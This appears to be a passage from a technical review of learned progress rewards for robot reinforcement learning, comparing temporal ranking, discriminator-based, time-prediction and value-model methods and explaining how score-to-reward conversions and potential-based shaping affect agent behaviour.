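The main experiment used a physical robot arm holding an ultrasound probe. Burke and colleagues hid a lump of Blu Tack, about 30 by 20 millimetres, in a soft container of gel. A person guided the arm by hand through ten searches for a clear view of the lump. The reward model learned from the ultrasound images alone.

To check the rewards, the researchers collected 5,000 human comparisons of image quality and used them to rank about 5,000 images from the demonstrations. Temporal ranking agreed with the human order better than maximum entropy, linear labels or similarity to a final image did. Part of its advantage over maximum entropy comes from having more training examples. It trained on 50,000 pairs, while maximum entropy had ten examples because it treats each demonstration as one.

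The robot then searched for the lump on its own. As it moved, a second Gaussian process learned to predict the reward from the probe's position. The robot chose where to go next by weighing the predicted reward against the prediction's uncertainty. Over 15 trials with each reward, the human-based quality ratings of the final images averaged 0.254 with temporal ranking and 0.119 with maximum entropy. With the maximum entropy reward, the robot missed the lump more often, and when it found the lump, its view was often off-centre.

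The scanning trials were a harder test of the reward than sorting recorded frames, because the robot was searching for high-scoring images. The test was still mild, since the search covered a box of only 50 by 50 by 30 millimetres and didn't require training a policy over thousands of attempts. The trials also left out linear labels, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from tolerating dips.

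### Ranking with a discriminator

A robot that learns by reinforcement learning reaches many states that no demonstrator visited. The Gaussian process of Burke and colleagues gives such states a neutral reward. *Rank2Reward*, by Yang and colleagues, uses an ordinary neural network, and the ranking loss does not limit that network's scores outside the demonstrations. The method adds a second network, a discriminator, to keep the robot near states like those in the demonstrations.

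The ranking network comes first. It trains on pairs of demonstration frames with the Bradley–Terry loss and then stays fixed. Yang and colleagues set the score of the starting state to 0 and define

p(s) = σ(u(s))

which is the model's probability that state s is further along than the start. The ranking part of the reward is log p(s). Using it alone would encourage the policy to look for states with mistakenly high scores, so they subtract a penalty for straying from the demonstrations. Write dᴱ(s) for how often state s occurs in the demonstrations and dᵖ(s) for how often the policy visits it. The policy should maximize

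E[log p(s)] − α E[log(dᵖ(s)/dᴱ(s))]

where both averages run over the states that the policy visits and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Since the two averages cover the same states, they combine into one:

E[log p(s) + α log(dᴱ(s)/dᵖ(s))]

Neither frequency is known, and both would be hard to estimate for images. The discriminator D(s) supplies their ratio. It learns to estimate the probability that an image came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. With equal numbers of both in training, the ideal answer is D = dᴱ/(dᴱ + dᵖ), so D/(1 − D) equals dᴱ/dᵖ. The final reward is

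r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

During practice, the robot repeatedly collects rollouts, retrains the discriminator on them and improves the policy with the updated reward. If the policy visited exactly the states in the demonstrations, D would be 0.5 everywhere and its term would be zero.

The two terms differ greatly in range. Over the task, p(s) can rise only from 0.5 to 1, so log p(s) can rise only from −0.69 to 0. With α at 1, the discriminator term subtracts the same 0.69 from the reward for a state that the policy visits twice as often as the demonstrators do. The penalty can therefore cancel all the reward for progress before the policy has strayed very far from the demonstrations.

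The arbitrary gaps between scores also affect this reward. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four drawer frames give ranking rewards of −0.69, −0.31, −0.13 and −0.05. Scores of 0, 5, 10 and 15 give −0.69, −0.007 and almost zero for the last two. The order is the same, but the second reward hardly distinguishes a drawer that has begun to close from one that is shut. How long the ranking network trains can therefore change how much guidance the robot gets near the end of the task.

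### Mazes, simulated tasks and a real arm

Yang and colleagues use a two-dimensional maze with two walls, where the state is the agent's position, to show why they added the discriminator. After training on 20 demonstrations, the ranking network gave high scores to some regions that no demonstrator had entered, so an agent that always moved towards a higher score might not reach the goal. As the policy trained, the discriminator learned to recognize those regions as unlike the demonstrations, and the combined reward there fell. To address the same problem, *PROGRESSOR* (2025) instead refines its progress estimates while the policy trains.

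The simulated experiments used eight Meta-World tasks. The policies took only images as input and trained for 1.5 million steps, and the researchers measured average return under the benchmark's hand-written reward. Rank2Reward was clearly best at hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembly. It roughly matched the best competing method at reaching and closing a door. ROT, which uses optimal transport to reward a rollout for matching a demonstration, did noticeably better than Rank2Reward at pushing an object and opening a door. The researchers ran ROT without the parts that imitate the demonstrator's actions, because their setting has no recorded actions.

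The most informative comparison is with AIRL, whose reward in these tests was log D − log(1 − D), the discriminator term of Rank2Reward without the ranking. The two methods performed similarly at reaching, pushing and opening a door, so ranking seems to have made a large difference on about half of the tasks. Each result is an average over only three training runs, so small differences between the curves mean little.

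An experiment on a real five-jointed arm compared the method with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which also rewards a robot for reaching states that a discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
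| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | failed |
| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | failed |

Rank2Reward learned even the harder tasks in under two hours of practice. A discriminator alone gives the robot little guidance while everything it does looks unlike the demonstrations, and the ranking term seems to provide that guidance. The table has one number per task and no results for the ranking alone, so we can't tell from it how much the discriminator helped on the real arm.

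Yang and colleagues also used 20,000 clips from Ego4D to train a version that takes a goal image. On four randomly chosen held-out clips, the reward generally rose when the goal was the clip's own last frame but didn't rise consistently when the goal came from elsewhere. They didn't train any robots with this reward. The weaknesses they list for the method include the discriminator's sensitivity to background changes, the instability of adversarial training and the need for a separate reward for each task.

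### Positive rewards and tasks without an end

The value rises from one step to the next only if the reward is less than (1 − γ) times the current value. Yang and colleagues assume that the reward is positive, but a positive reward can be above or below this limit. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ten steps remain. If every step has a reward of 1, the value falls from 6.5 at the first step to 1 at the last. If the first nine steps each have a reward of 0.01 and the last has a reward of 1, the value rises from 0.45 to 1.

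The journal version of probabilistic temporal ranking includes experiments that show what happens when the assumption of rising value fails. Burke and colleagues trained the neural version of their model on 100 demonstrations from trained agents, in five simulated control tasks without images. The agent has to swing something up in Pendulum and Acrobot, and keep a simulated body moving forward in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The table gives the average return of the best of three training runs (higher is better).

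| Task | Demonstrator | Temporal ranking | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −150 | −189 | −315 | −948 |
| Acrobot | −74 | −82 | −293 | −78 |
| Hopper | 3,437 | 183 | 3,416 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,194 | 131 | 1,220 | 1,000 |
| Ant | 801 | −1,559 | 886 | −15 |

Temporal ranking came close to the demonstrator on both swinging tasks and failed on all three moving tasks. In the moving tasks, a good stride late in a run is worth no more than the same stride early in the run, so the order of the frames contains almost no information about what to do. GAIL does not use the order, and it matched the demonstrators on all three. In Rank2Reward, the discriminator might still lead to a good policy on such a task, but the ranking term would reward the wrong thing.

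### Ranking combined with language

Rank2Reward needs a new reward model for each task. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained one model for many tasks by adding a description of the task in words. They justify a rising score only when the true reward is for reaching a goal, which makes their argument narrower than that of Yang and colleagues, but sounder.

The model computes a score S(v₁:ₜ, c) for how well the first t frames of video v match description c. It starts from CLIP's image and text networks and combines their outputs with a transformer, a network that can use the order of the frames. Because the score depends on all the frames up to t, it could in principle differ between a first and second visit to the same place.

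Two losses train it. A contrastive loss, similar to the one in LIV, raises the score of each full video with its own description above its score with other descriptions, and does the same for each description with other videos. The ranking loss for a video is

Σₜ max(0, S(v₁:ₜ, c) − S(v₁:ₜ₊₁, c))

which is the total of all the falls in score from one frame to the next. For the four drawer frames, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a loss of 0, and scores of 0, 2, 1 and 3 have a loss of 1. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one stops at zero once the score no longer falls, so it doesn't keep widening the gaps, and it allows the score to stay level during a pause.

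The ranking loss also allows the score to stay level throughout. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0 have a ranking loss of zero, so only the contrastive loss can make the score rise. It may not do so, because, as Alakuijala and colleagues point out, a model can match many videos to their descriptions just by recognizing the objects in the scene. A drawer is visible from the first frame, so a model that only detects drawers could give a high, constant score and do well on both losses.

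Failed attempts help close the loophole. The researchers add them to the contrastive loss as videos without a description, so a description of closing the drawer has to match a successful video better than a video in which the drawer is visible but stays open. They leave the failures out of the ranking loss because later frames of a failed attempt may not show more progress than earlier ones.

For their first experiment, Alakuijala and colleagues collected 2,000 successful videos from 50 Meta-World tasks. They made 1,600 failures by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. The policies received exact object positions, and their reward combined the model's score with a much larger bonus for success. They tested 25 tasks, measuring success on each at the point when a policy trained on the hand-written reward would have solved it. The average success rate was 78%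 with the learned reward and 58% with the success bonus alone.

They then trained the model on 40 of the tasks and tested it on six of the others. The success rate was 72%, compared with 41% for the success bonus alone and 59% for LOREL, the strongest earlier method. The figures for the two learned rewards have errors of about 10 points, so the lead over LOREL is uncertain. A model trained only on videos of other robots, most of them in real laboratories, reached 63% on the original 25 tasks. That is 5 points above the success bonus, with errors of about 4 points on each figure.

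These results are for the whole method, and the evidence about the ranking loss itself is weaker. In a separate simulator, Alakuijala and colleagues gave the model several videos with the same starting scene and tested whether it gave the highest score to the one in which the robot grasped the object described. The model was right in 80.0% of cases without the ranking loss and 88.4% with the ranking loss at its best weight. However, there were only 19 test cases, so the average gain was fewer than two cases, and the researchers used the same cases to choose the weight.

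### Later tests of ranking

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis et al., 2026) avoids the problem of arbitrary gaps by using only the order of the frames. Every 15 steps, a vision-language model receives the latest frames, with all but the first shuffled, and ranks them by progress. The reward is the rank correlation between this ranking and the true order, which ranges from −1 to 1. Stretching the scores can't change the reward, but a small advance in the right order can receive as much reward as a large one.

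On three levels of Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle, policies trained with this reward succeeded in 100%, 72% and 32% of attempts. With an adapted version of Rank2Reward, the rates were 60%, 20% and 13%. Rank2Reward's total reward had almost no correlation with success during training, which suggests that it gave the policy little useful guidance on these levels. Two of the levels require backtracking out of dead ends, which is hard to reward with a score that rises with time.

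On Meta-World, rewards from ranking alone, including the new one, did worse than rewards that combined ranking with a discriminator, which supports Yang and colleagues' decision to add one. Maksyuta and colleagues attribute this to the exploration these tasks require, and to high scores for some attempts that looked plausible but failed. With equal computing time, their method did better than Rank2Reward at reaching and at opening and closing a door, about as well at opening a drawer, and worse at hammering and pressing a button.

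In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) criticize Rank2Reward for predicting which of two frames comes later without modelling how far apart they are. Their model instead predicts the signed distance in time between the frames. It beat Rank2Reward and the other methods in the comparison on nine of ten Meta-World tasks.

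## Predicting elapsed time and time remaining

Stretching the scores lowers a ranking loss, so the scores don't reliably measure how much progress separates two frames. A model that predicts an amount of time is trained to match a specific number, and its loss penalizes overshooting as well as falling short. Like a ranking loss, VIP's loss has no such target. Liu and colleagues prove that multiplying the correct distances by ever larger constants lowers it without limit. The drawback of predicting time is that the labels depend on the demonstrator's speed as well as on how much of the task was done.

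### Three time targets

For frame t of a demonstration with T frames, a model can learn to predict:

- Normalized time, t/T.
- Steps remaining, T − t.
- Signed temporal distance between two frames u and v, which is v − u. It is positive if v comes later and negative if v comes earlier. Dividing it by the length of the demonstration gives a fraction between −1 and 1.

Suppose the task is to open a drawer and take out a spoon. One demonstrator has the drawer open at frame 30 and finishes at frame 100. A second hesitates over the handle, has the drawer open at frame 120 and finishes at frame 200. A third makes the same movements as the first at half the speed. The table gives the labels for the moment the drawer is open.

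| Target | First demonstrator | Hesitant demonstrator | Half-speed demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized time | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Steps remaining | 70 | 80 | 140 |
| Distance from the first frame, in steps | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Distance to the next frame, as a fraction | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A model trained on the first two demonstrations gets nearly the same image with normalized times of 0.30 and 0.60. The squared error, (0.30 − x)² + (0.60 − x)², is smallest at the average, x = 0.45, which is wrong for both. The average can also put states in the wrong order. If only the first demonstration shows a particular grip on the spoon, at frame 40, that image gets a score of 0.40. When a robot opens the drawer and then grips the spoon this way, its score falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Predicting steps remaining works better here, because the average of 75 is within five steps of both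 labels. Pairwise ranking avoids the conflict because the order is the same in both demonstrations.

Each target makes a different assumption about speed. Normalized time assumes that each part of the task takes the same share of every demonstration, unless someone also labels where the stages begin. A uniform change of pace doesn't affect the label, which is why the first and third demonstrators have the same one. Steps remaining assumes that the rest of the task always takes the same number of steps. Hesitation before a frame doesn't affect its label, but hesitation after it does, and so does working slowly throughout. A signed distance in steps depends only on the pace between the two frames. Dividing it by the length of the video makes it depend on the rest of the demonstration too, so one frame of the same hand movement counts for half as much progress in the hesitant demonstration as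 in the first.

### Goal proximity

Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, trained a network f to predict a discounted version of the number of steps remaining. The target for frame t is δᵀ⁻ᵗ, with δ set to 0.95. This "goal proximity" is 1 at the end of the demonstration, 0.60 ten steps earlier and 0.03 seventy steps earlier. The target therefore changes quickly near the goal and hardly at all at the start of a long task. But most of the demonstrations were short. Demonstrations of a simulated arm picking up a block averaged 33 steps, so their targets started at about 0.18.

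Lee and colleagues' target depends on the demonstrator's speed, although they write that slow and fast demonstrations give the same progress. Halving the speed doubles the steps remaining, so a state's target would fall from 0.60 to 0.36. Normalized time would stay the same if the whole task slowed down equally.

The loss has two parts, one for demonstrations and one for the policy's own rollouts:

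E[(f(s) − δᵀ⁻ᵗ)²] over demonstrations + E[f(s)²] over rollouts

The second part pushes the score of every state that the policy visits towards 0, which discourages the policy from seeking out unfamiliar states with mistakenly high scores. The discriminator in Rank2Reward has a similar purpose. But the second part also penalizes success, because if a state is equally common in the demonstrations and the rollouts, the best prediction is δᵀ⁻ᵗ/2, half the correct value. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) criticizes these labels for discouraging exploration, since a state on a shorter route than the demonstrator's also gets a target of 0.

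The reward for moving from state s to s′ is the gain in proximity minus a penalty for uncertainty:

R = f(s′) − f(s) − λU(s′)

Lee and colleagues trained five networks and used the average of their predictions as f and the standard deviation as U. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty.

They tested the proximity method on six simulated tasks in which the robot met starting positions or goals that the demonstrations didn't cover. The networks received maps or exact positions, not camera images. In a navigation task with demonstrations for only a quarter of the starting positions and goals, the policy succeeded nearly every time after two million steps. Directly imitating the demonstrators' actions, which the proximity method never saw, worked about 60% of the time. The policy picked up a block in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 40% for the best alternative, and pushed one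 to its target in more than 90%. A simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in 35% of attempts, compared with 1% to 7% for other methods that learned without actions. Methods that had the actions did better.

The gain in proximity worked poorly as a reward for turning a block in a simulated hand. Lee and colleagues replaced it with log f(s) − log(1 − f(s)), which is negative whenever f is below 0.5 and so encourages the policy to finish quickly. With this reward, their method beat the adversarial methods on that task too.

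### Signed distances between frames

TimeRewarder, the model of Liu and colleagues, takes two frames and predicts the signed distance between them as a fraction of the demonstration:

d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

Training uses each kind of pair in both orders, and reversing a pair flips the sign of its label, so 0.2 becomes −0.2. The backward pairs show the model what losing progress might look like, without any recorded failures. However, they only cover losses that look like the demonstration played backwards. For a throwing task, that leaves out a ball slipping from the gripper and rolling off the table.

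The reward will compare neighbouring frames, so Liu and colleagues make short gaps common in training. They choose a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In a 100-frame video, about 19% of the training pairs are neighbours, compared with 2% if every pair were equally likely.

The network spreads its prediction over 20 bins between −1 and 1 instead of outputting one number. The label is "two-hot", meaning it divides its weight between the two bins nearest to the true distance. One step forward in a 100-frame video is a distance of 0.01, much less than the width of a bin. Its label puts about 60% of the weight on the bin just above zero and 40% on the bin just below. For one step backward, the shares are reversed. The loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the prediction, and the average of the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities, gives the distance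 d̂.

During practice, the reward at each step is

r = d̂(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) + α · success

where oₜ is the camera image at step t, and success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 attempts, although the results on three tasks changed little with other values.

For each of ten Meta-World tasks, Liu and colleagues learned a reward from 100 videos and trained policies with it for 200,000 steps. The policies succeeded almost every time on nine of the tasks, and on nine they did better than policies trained with the benchmark's hand-written reward. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment eight times, so their results are firmer evidence than those from the Rank2Reward experiments, which had three runs per task.

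When Liu and colleagues trained on the learned reward alone, without the success bonus, the policies completed parts of the tasks but never succeeded within the 200,000 steps. The learned reward seems to have brought the robot close enough to the goal to earn the bonus, which then reinforced the final movements. All the learned rewards in the main comparison had the same bonus, so it doesn't explain TimeRewarder's lead over the others.

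The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table lists the tasks on which they report the clearest losses.

| Change | Tasks with the clearest losses |
|---|---|
| Only forward pairs | Pushing with a stick, basketball |
| No preference for short gaps | Pushing with a stick, opening a window |
| One predicted number instead of bins | Basketball, disassembly |

Failed grasps are common in the stick-pushing and basketball tasks, and without backward pairs the model scored them as partial successes. *PROGRESSOR*, which also predicts only forward progress, showed a similar pattern. Another variant, which predicted normalized time from a single frame, also did worse than the full method. This comparison is close to a direct test of the two time targets, since the tasks and image network were the same, but the variant also lacked the preference for short gaps.

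In one failed attempt at opening a window, the robot made the right movement in mid-air without touching the handle. Scores from VIP and Rank2Reward still rose, while TimeRewarder's rose only when the robot did something useful to the window. Liu and colleagues show only one successful and one failed attempt for each of two tasks, so the examples illustrate how the rewards differ but can't establish how often TimeRewarder gets such cases right.

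They also tested whether human videos could replace most of the robot videos. On three tasks, 20 videos of people and a single Meta-World demonstration worked much better together than either did alone.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that predicts changes in progress usually has to add them up to find the overall progress, so its errors can accumulate. A model that predicts the total directly avoids this problem. An error of 0.002 per step is a fifth of a normal step in a 100-frame demonstration, but over 200 steps it adds up to 0.4 of the task.

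### Steps to go as a reward

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, predict steps remaining with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web. They start from PaLI, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, and train it on robot demonstrations in two ways. It learns to output the demonstrator's next action, and it learns to predict how many steps remain until a goal g. The goal can be any outcome later in the same recording, so one demonstration can supply many goals. If the goal occurs at step t′, the loss for the second task is

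−log p(t′ − t | oₜ, g)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct number of steps. On a table-top task with recordings of up to about 100 steps, the model chooses among 50 bins. On a two-armed insertion task, it has a separate output for each number from 0 to 300.

The average of this predicted distribution, d(o, g), supplies the reward:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

A robot that works at the demonstrators' pace receives a reward of about 1 per step. The reward is higher if the robot works faster, and negative if it drops something and so has more work left. The robot also uses the same prediction to detect success, which it declares when d falls below a few steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this more reliable than training a separate output to recognize success.

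The negative of d is the demonstrator's value function for a reward of −1 per step, without discounting. It measures how long the people in the data would take from that state, which can be much longer than necessary. Writing V for this value and γ for the discount factor in later training, the reward splits into two parts:

r = (1 − γ)V(oₜ₊₁) + [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)]

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping. The first term is a penalty that grows with the number of steps remaining. With the γ of 0.9 that the researchers used, the penalty in a state 50 steps from the goal is 5 per step, so the policy does best by moving quickly to states from which the demonstrators would soon finish.

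To practise, the robot attempts the task while a frozen copy of the model calculates rewards. The researchers then increase the probability of each action in proportion to the discounted rewards that followed it, a method called REINFORCE. On LanguageTable, where an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table, the results were:

| Setting | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
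| Simulation, trained on 10% of the demonstrations | 45% | 75% |
| Real robots | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Pushing a banana on real robots | 63% | 85% |
| Simulation, trained on real-robot data | 22% | 59% |

In the first setting, the model practised for about a tenth as many episodes as it had seen in demonstrations. Using eight times as many demonstrations without practice raised success only to 60%. In the real-robot experiments, one person looked after three or four robots for about 20 hours, resetting the table but never scoring an attempt. The banana experiment tested whether the reward carried over to something new, since the robot's training data contained no bananas. Two robots practised for about eight hours and learned to push the banana by its middle or its tips so that it wouldn't spin.

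Much of this improvement seems to depend on the web-trained model. A reward model with PaLI's architecture but no pre-training produced little improvement when demonstrations were scarce. The fully pre-trained model's reward also led to better policies with 20% of the data than the reward from a model with separately trained image and language parts did with 80%.

Unlike TimeRewarder's policies, these started with some ability to do the task, which makes it easier for a learned reward to help. In the insertion task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers supplemented the predicted time with a small bonus for true success. Training for too long could lower the success rate again.

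### What a distribution keeps

TimeRewarder and the steps-to-go model both predict a distribution, while the proximity network of Lee and colleagues predicts one number. Training with squared error moves a single prediction toward the average of the labels, and training with cross-entropy moves a predicted distribution toward their frequencies. If half the training images of an open drawer have a normalized time of 0.30 and half have 0.60, the best single prediction is 0.45. The best distribution puts half its weight near each label, so it still shows that there were two different answers.

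Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot that passes through the same view twice, once while reaching for a drawer and once while withdrawing its hand. If the first visit is four steps from the end and the second is one, a model given only the current image learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps. Predicting a distribution would show both possibilities, but only earlier frames could show which is correct.

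When the future is uncertain, the predicted distribution over the steps remaining can also have several peaks. In one insertion attempt that Ghasemipour and colleagues plot, the robot is about to finish, and the model puts most of the probability on a small number of remaining steps. The gripper then releases the peg too soon. In the next frame, the distribution spreads into several peaks, some for a quick recovery and others for longer ones. As the robot recovers, the distribution narrows to a single peak again. An average would show the rise in expected time but not the separate peaks.

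Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of finishing in 5 steps and a 50% chance of finishing in 95. The average is 50, the same as for a state in which the robot will certainly need 50 steps. A cautious robot might prefer the certain state, and a human supervisor might want to step in only during the risky one, but neither could tell the two states apart from the average alone.

Neither method uses this extra information in its reward, because both average the distribution first. For the open drawer, that average is 0.45 again. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the average for simplicity and suggest that future work try measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. Bins can still help during training. Liu and colleagues found that predicting a single number did worse, which they attribute to direct regression smoothing over brief, decisive moments such as lifting the ball. Their results were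 similar with 10, 20 or 30 bins.

### The value model in π∗0.6

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied time prediction to longer tasks, including folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Their model, also called π∗0.6, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its training method, RECAP, uses a separate value model to estimate which of the robot's past actions were good.

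The value model predicts the negative of the number of steps remaining. A person labels each episode as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the last, and the last step's reward is 0 after a success or a large penalty after a failure. A state from which the robot often fails therefore has a low value, even if the episode is nearly over. The models trained only on successful demonstrations have no success or failure labels to learn from.

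Amin and colleagues put tasks of different lengths on one scale by dividing the values by the length of the longest episode of the same task, which gives numbers between −1 and 0. This resembles normalized time, except that every recording of a task has the same divisor. If the longest drawer episode lasts 200 steps, the open drawer has a value of −0.35 in the first demonstration and −0.40 in the hesitant one, so the labels stay close together, as they do with plain steps remaining. The model is trained with cross-entropy to predict a distribution over 201 bins, and V is the mean of that distribution.

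The value doesn't go directly into a reward for reinforcement learning. During practice on a task, the researchers look 50 steps ahead in each recording and calculate an advantage, a measure of how much better things went than expected. Before scaling, and if the episode doesn't end first, it is

A = V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ) − 50

If the predicted time remaining falls from 400 steps to 320 over those 50 steps, the advantage is 30, because the robot did 80 steps' worth of work in 50. If the prediction falls only to 380, the advantage is −30.

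RECAP converts the advantage into a text label, positive or negative, and trains the policy on all the recorded actions with their labels. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, to prompt the kind of action that previously went better than expected. The threshold for a positive label is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's practice data qualifies. Only the ranking of the advantages then matters, so scaling them all equally would not change the labels. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, the researchers tightened the threshold so that only about 10% qualified. They also let people take over during some attempts and always labelled those corrections as positive.

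After collecting attempts, the researchers retrain both models and can repeat the cycle. Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rates. Success exceeded 90% on every main task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised hourly completions by 50%. Box assembly slowed after the first round but reached twice its original rate after the second.

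These are much longer and more varied tasks than pushing blocks, but the results don't show how much the time target contributed. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also used the same practice data to train the policy in two other ways. One weighted the recorded actions by advantages from the value model, and the other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither improved much on the policy from before practice, and RECAP achieved far more completions per hour than either. How the policy uses the value therefore matters a great deal. The researchers did not train a version with normalized time or pairwise ranking in place of steps remaining, so another target might have worked as well.

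## Turning a progress score into a reward

The same progress score can train a robot to finish a task, to stop just short of the end or to move back and forth forever, depending on how the score becomes a reward. Write Φ(s) for the score of state s, and suppose that a step takes the robot from s to s′. The main options are:

- **Paying the score.** The step earns Φ(s′).
- **Paying the change.** The step earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is negative if the robot loses progress.
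- **Paying only increases.** The step earns the change if it is positive and nothing otherwise.
- **Potential-based shaping.** The step earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the agent's discount factor, on top of a separate reward for truly completing the task.

Suppose a robot has at most 20 steps to plug in a lamp. The score is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 with the plug in the gripper, 0.9 with the plug against the socket, and 1.0 with the plug in the socket, which ends the episode. The robot can move between neighbouring stages in one step. It could finish in three steps, wait at 0.9 until time runs out, or alternate between 0.9 and 0.5. The table gives each behaviour's total undiscounted reward. The success reward is 1, and in the last two rows the score counts as zero once the episode is over.

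| Conversion | Finish | Wait at 0.9 | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the score | 2.4 | 17.6 | 14.0 |
| Paying the change | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Paying only increases | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Potential-based shaping with a success reward | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Potential-based shaping alone | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

### Waiting near the goal

If the reward at each step is the progress score, the robot stops receiving reward once it finishes the task. Its total reward is 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.4 if it finishes and 0.5 + 19 × 0.9 = 17.6 if it waits at a score of 0.9. A more accurate model would not help, because the score is already correct at every step.

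Discounting hardly helps either, since finishing earns more only if γ is below about 0.1. A success bonus works if it is larger than 15.2, the gap between the two totals, but in a 200-step episode it would have to be larger than 177.2. Letting the episode continue after success also works, because the robot then collects 1.0 on each remaining step, which brings its total in the shorter episode to 19.4 and makes finishing the better option. The same reward can therefore work in one laboratory and fail in another that ends each episode when the robot succeeds.

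Subtracting 1 from every score reverses the incentive. All the rewards are then zero or negative, so finishing earns −0.6 and waiting earns −2.4. XIRL's reward, the negative distance to the goal, has this form. But if failure also ends the episode, the robot can earn more by quitting early. A robot that makes steady progress from 0 to 1 over 20 steps collects −9.5, while one that knocks the lamp off the table on its first step collects −1. Pairwise ranking leaves the zero point of the score arbitrary, so with this conversion an arbitrary constant can determine whether the robot waits or quits.

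### Going back and forth

Rewarding only increases in the progress score avoids punishing a robot for noisy drops, but it also rewards the robot for regaining progress it has lost. Each time the score climbs back from 0.5 to 0.9, the robot receives another 0.4, and ten such climbs bring the total to 4.3. Noise adds reward even when the robot stands still. If the score flickers between 0.90 and 0.92, each upward flicker adds 0.02.

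In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses this experiment to introduce the problem.

### What the changes add up to

Paying the full change removes the profit from going in circles, because every loss cancels an earlier gain. Over n steps, without discounting, the total is

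[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each score between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain.

The robot's only incentive to finish is now the difference between final scores of 0.9 and 1.0. If the model mistakenly gives 1.0 to a plug that is only resting against the socket, the incentive disappears.

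Even with correct scores, a gain of 0.1 for finishing may be too small to justify a risky last step. Suppose a failed insertion drops the plug, leaving the robot with a score of 0.5 and no way to recover. Trying then gains 0.1 or loses 0.4, so waiting is better unless the attempt succeeds more than 80% of the time. A success bonus of 1 lowers that threshold to about 27%, but if only success matters, the robot should always try.

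### The policy-invariance theorem

Potential-based shaping differs from paying the change in three ways. It multiplies the next score by γ, sets the score to zero when the episode ends, and adds a true success reward. The first of these makes the sum telescope for an agent that discounts later rewards:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

where t runs from 0 to n − 1. The robot's behaviour can't affect Φ(s₀), the score of the starting state. It can affect Φ(sₙ), but setting the final score to zero removes that term. In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero by itself as long as the scores are bounded. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does.

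Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding such rewards to a task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. (Evan Porteus had published a similar result in 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*.) The proof that Klassen presents uses the Bellman equation. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and R for the task reward. Then

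Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The value of any policy shifts by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

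The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate, so if the robot also gets a true reward for success, a wrong progress score can slow its learning but can't change which policy is best. Without the success reward, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, as in the last row of the table, so the reward can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

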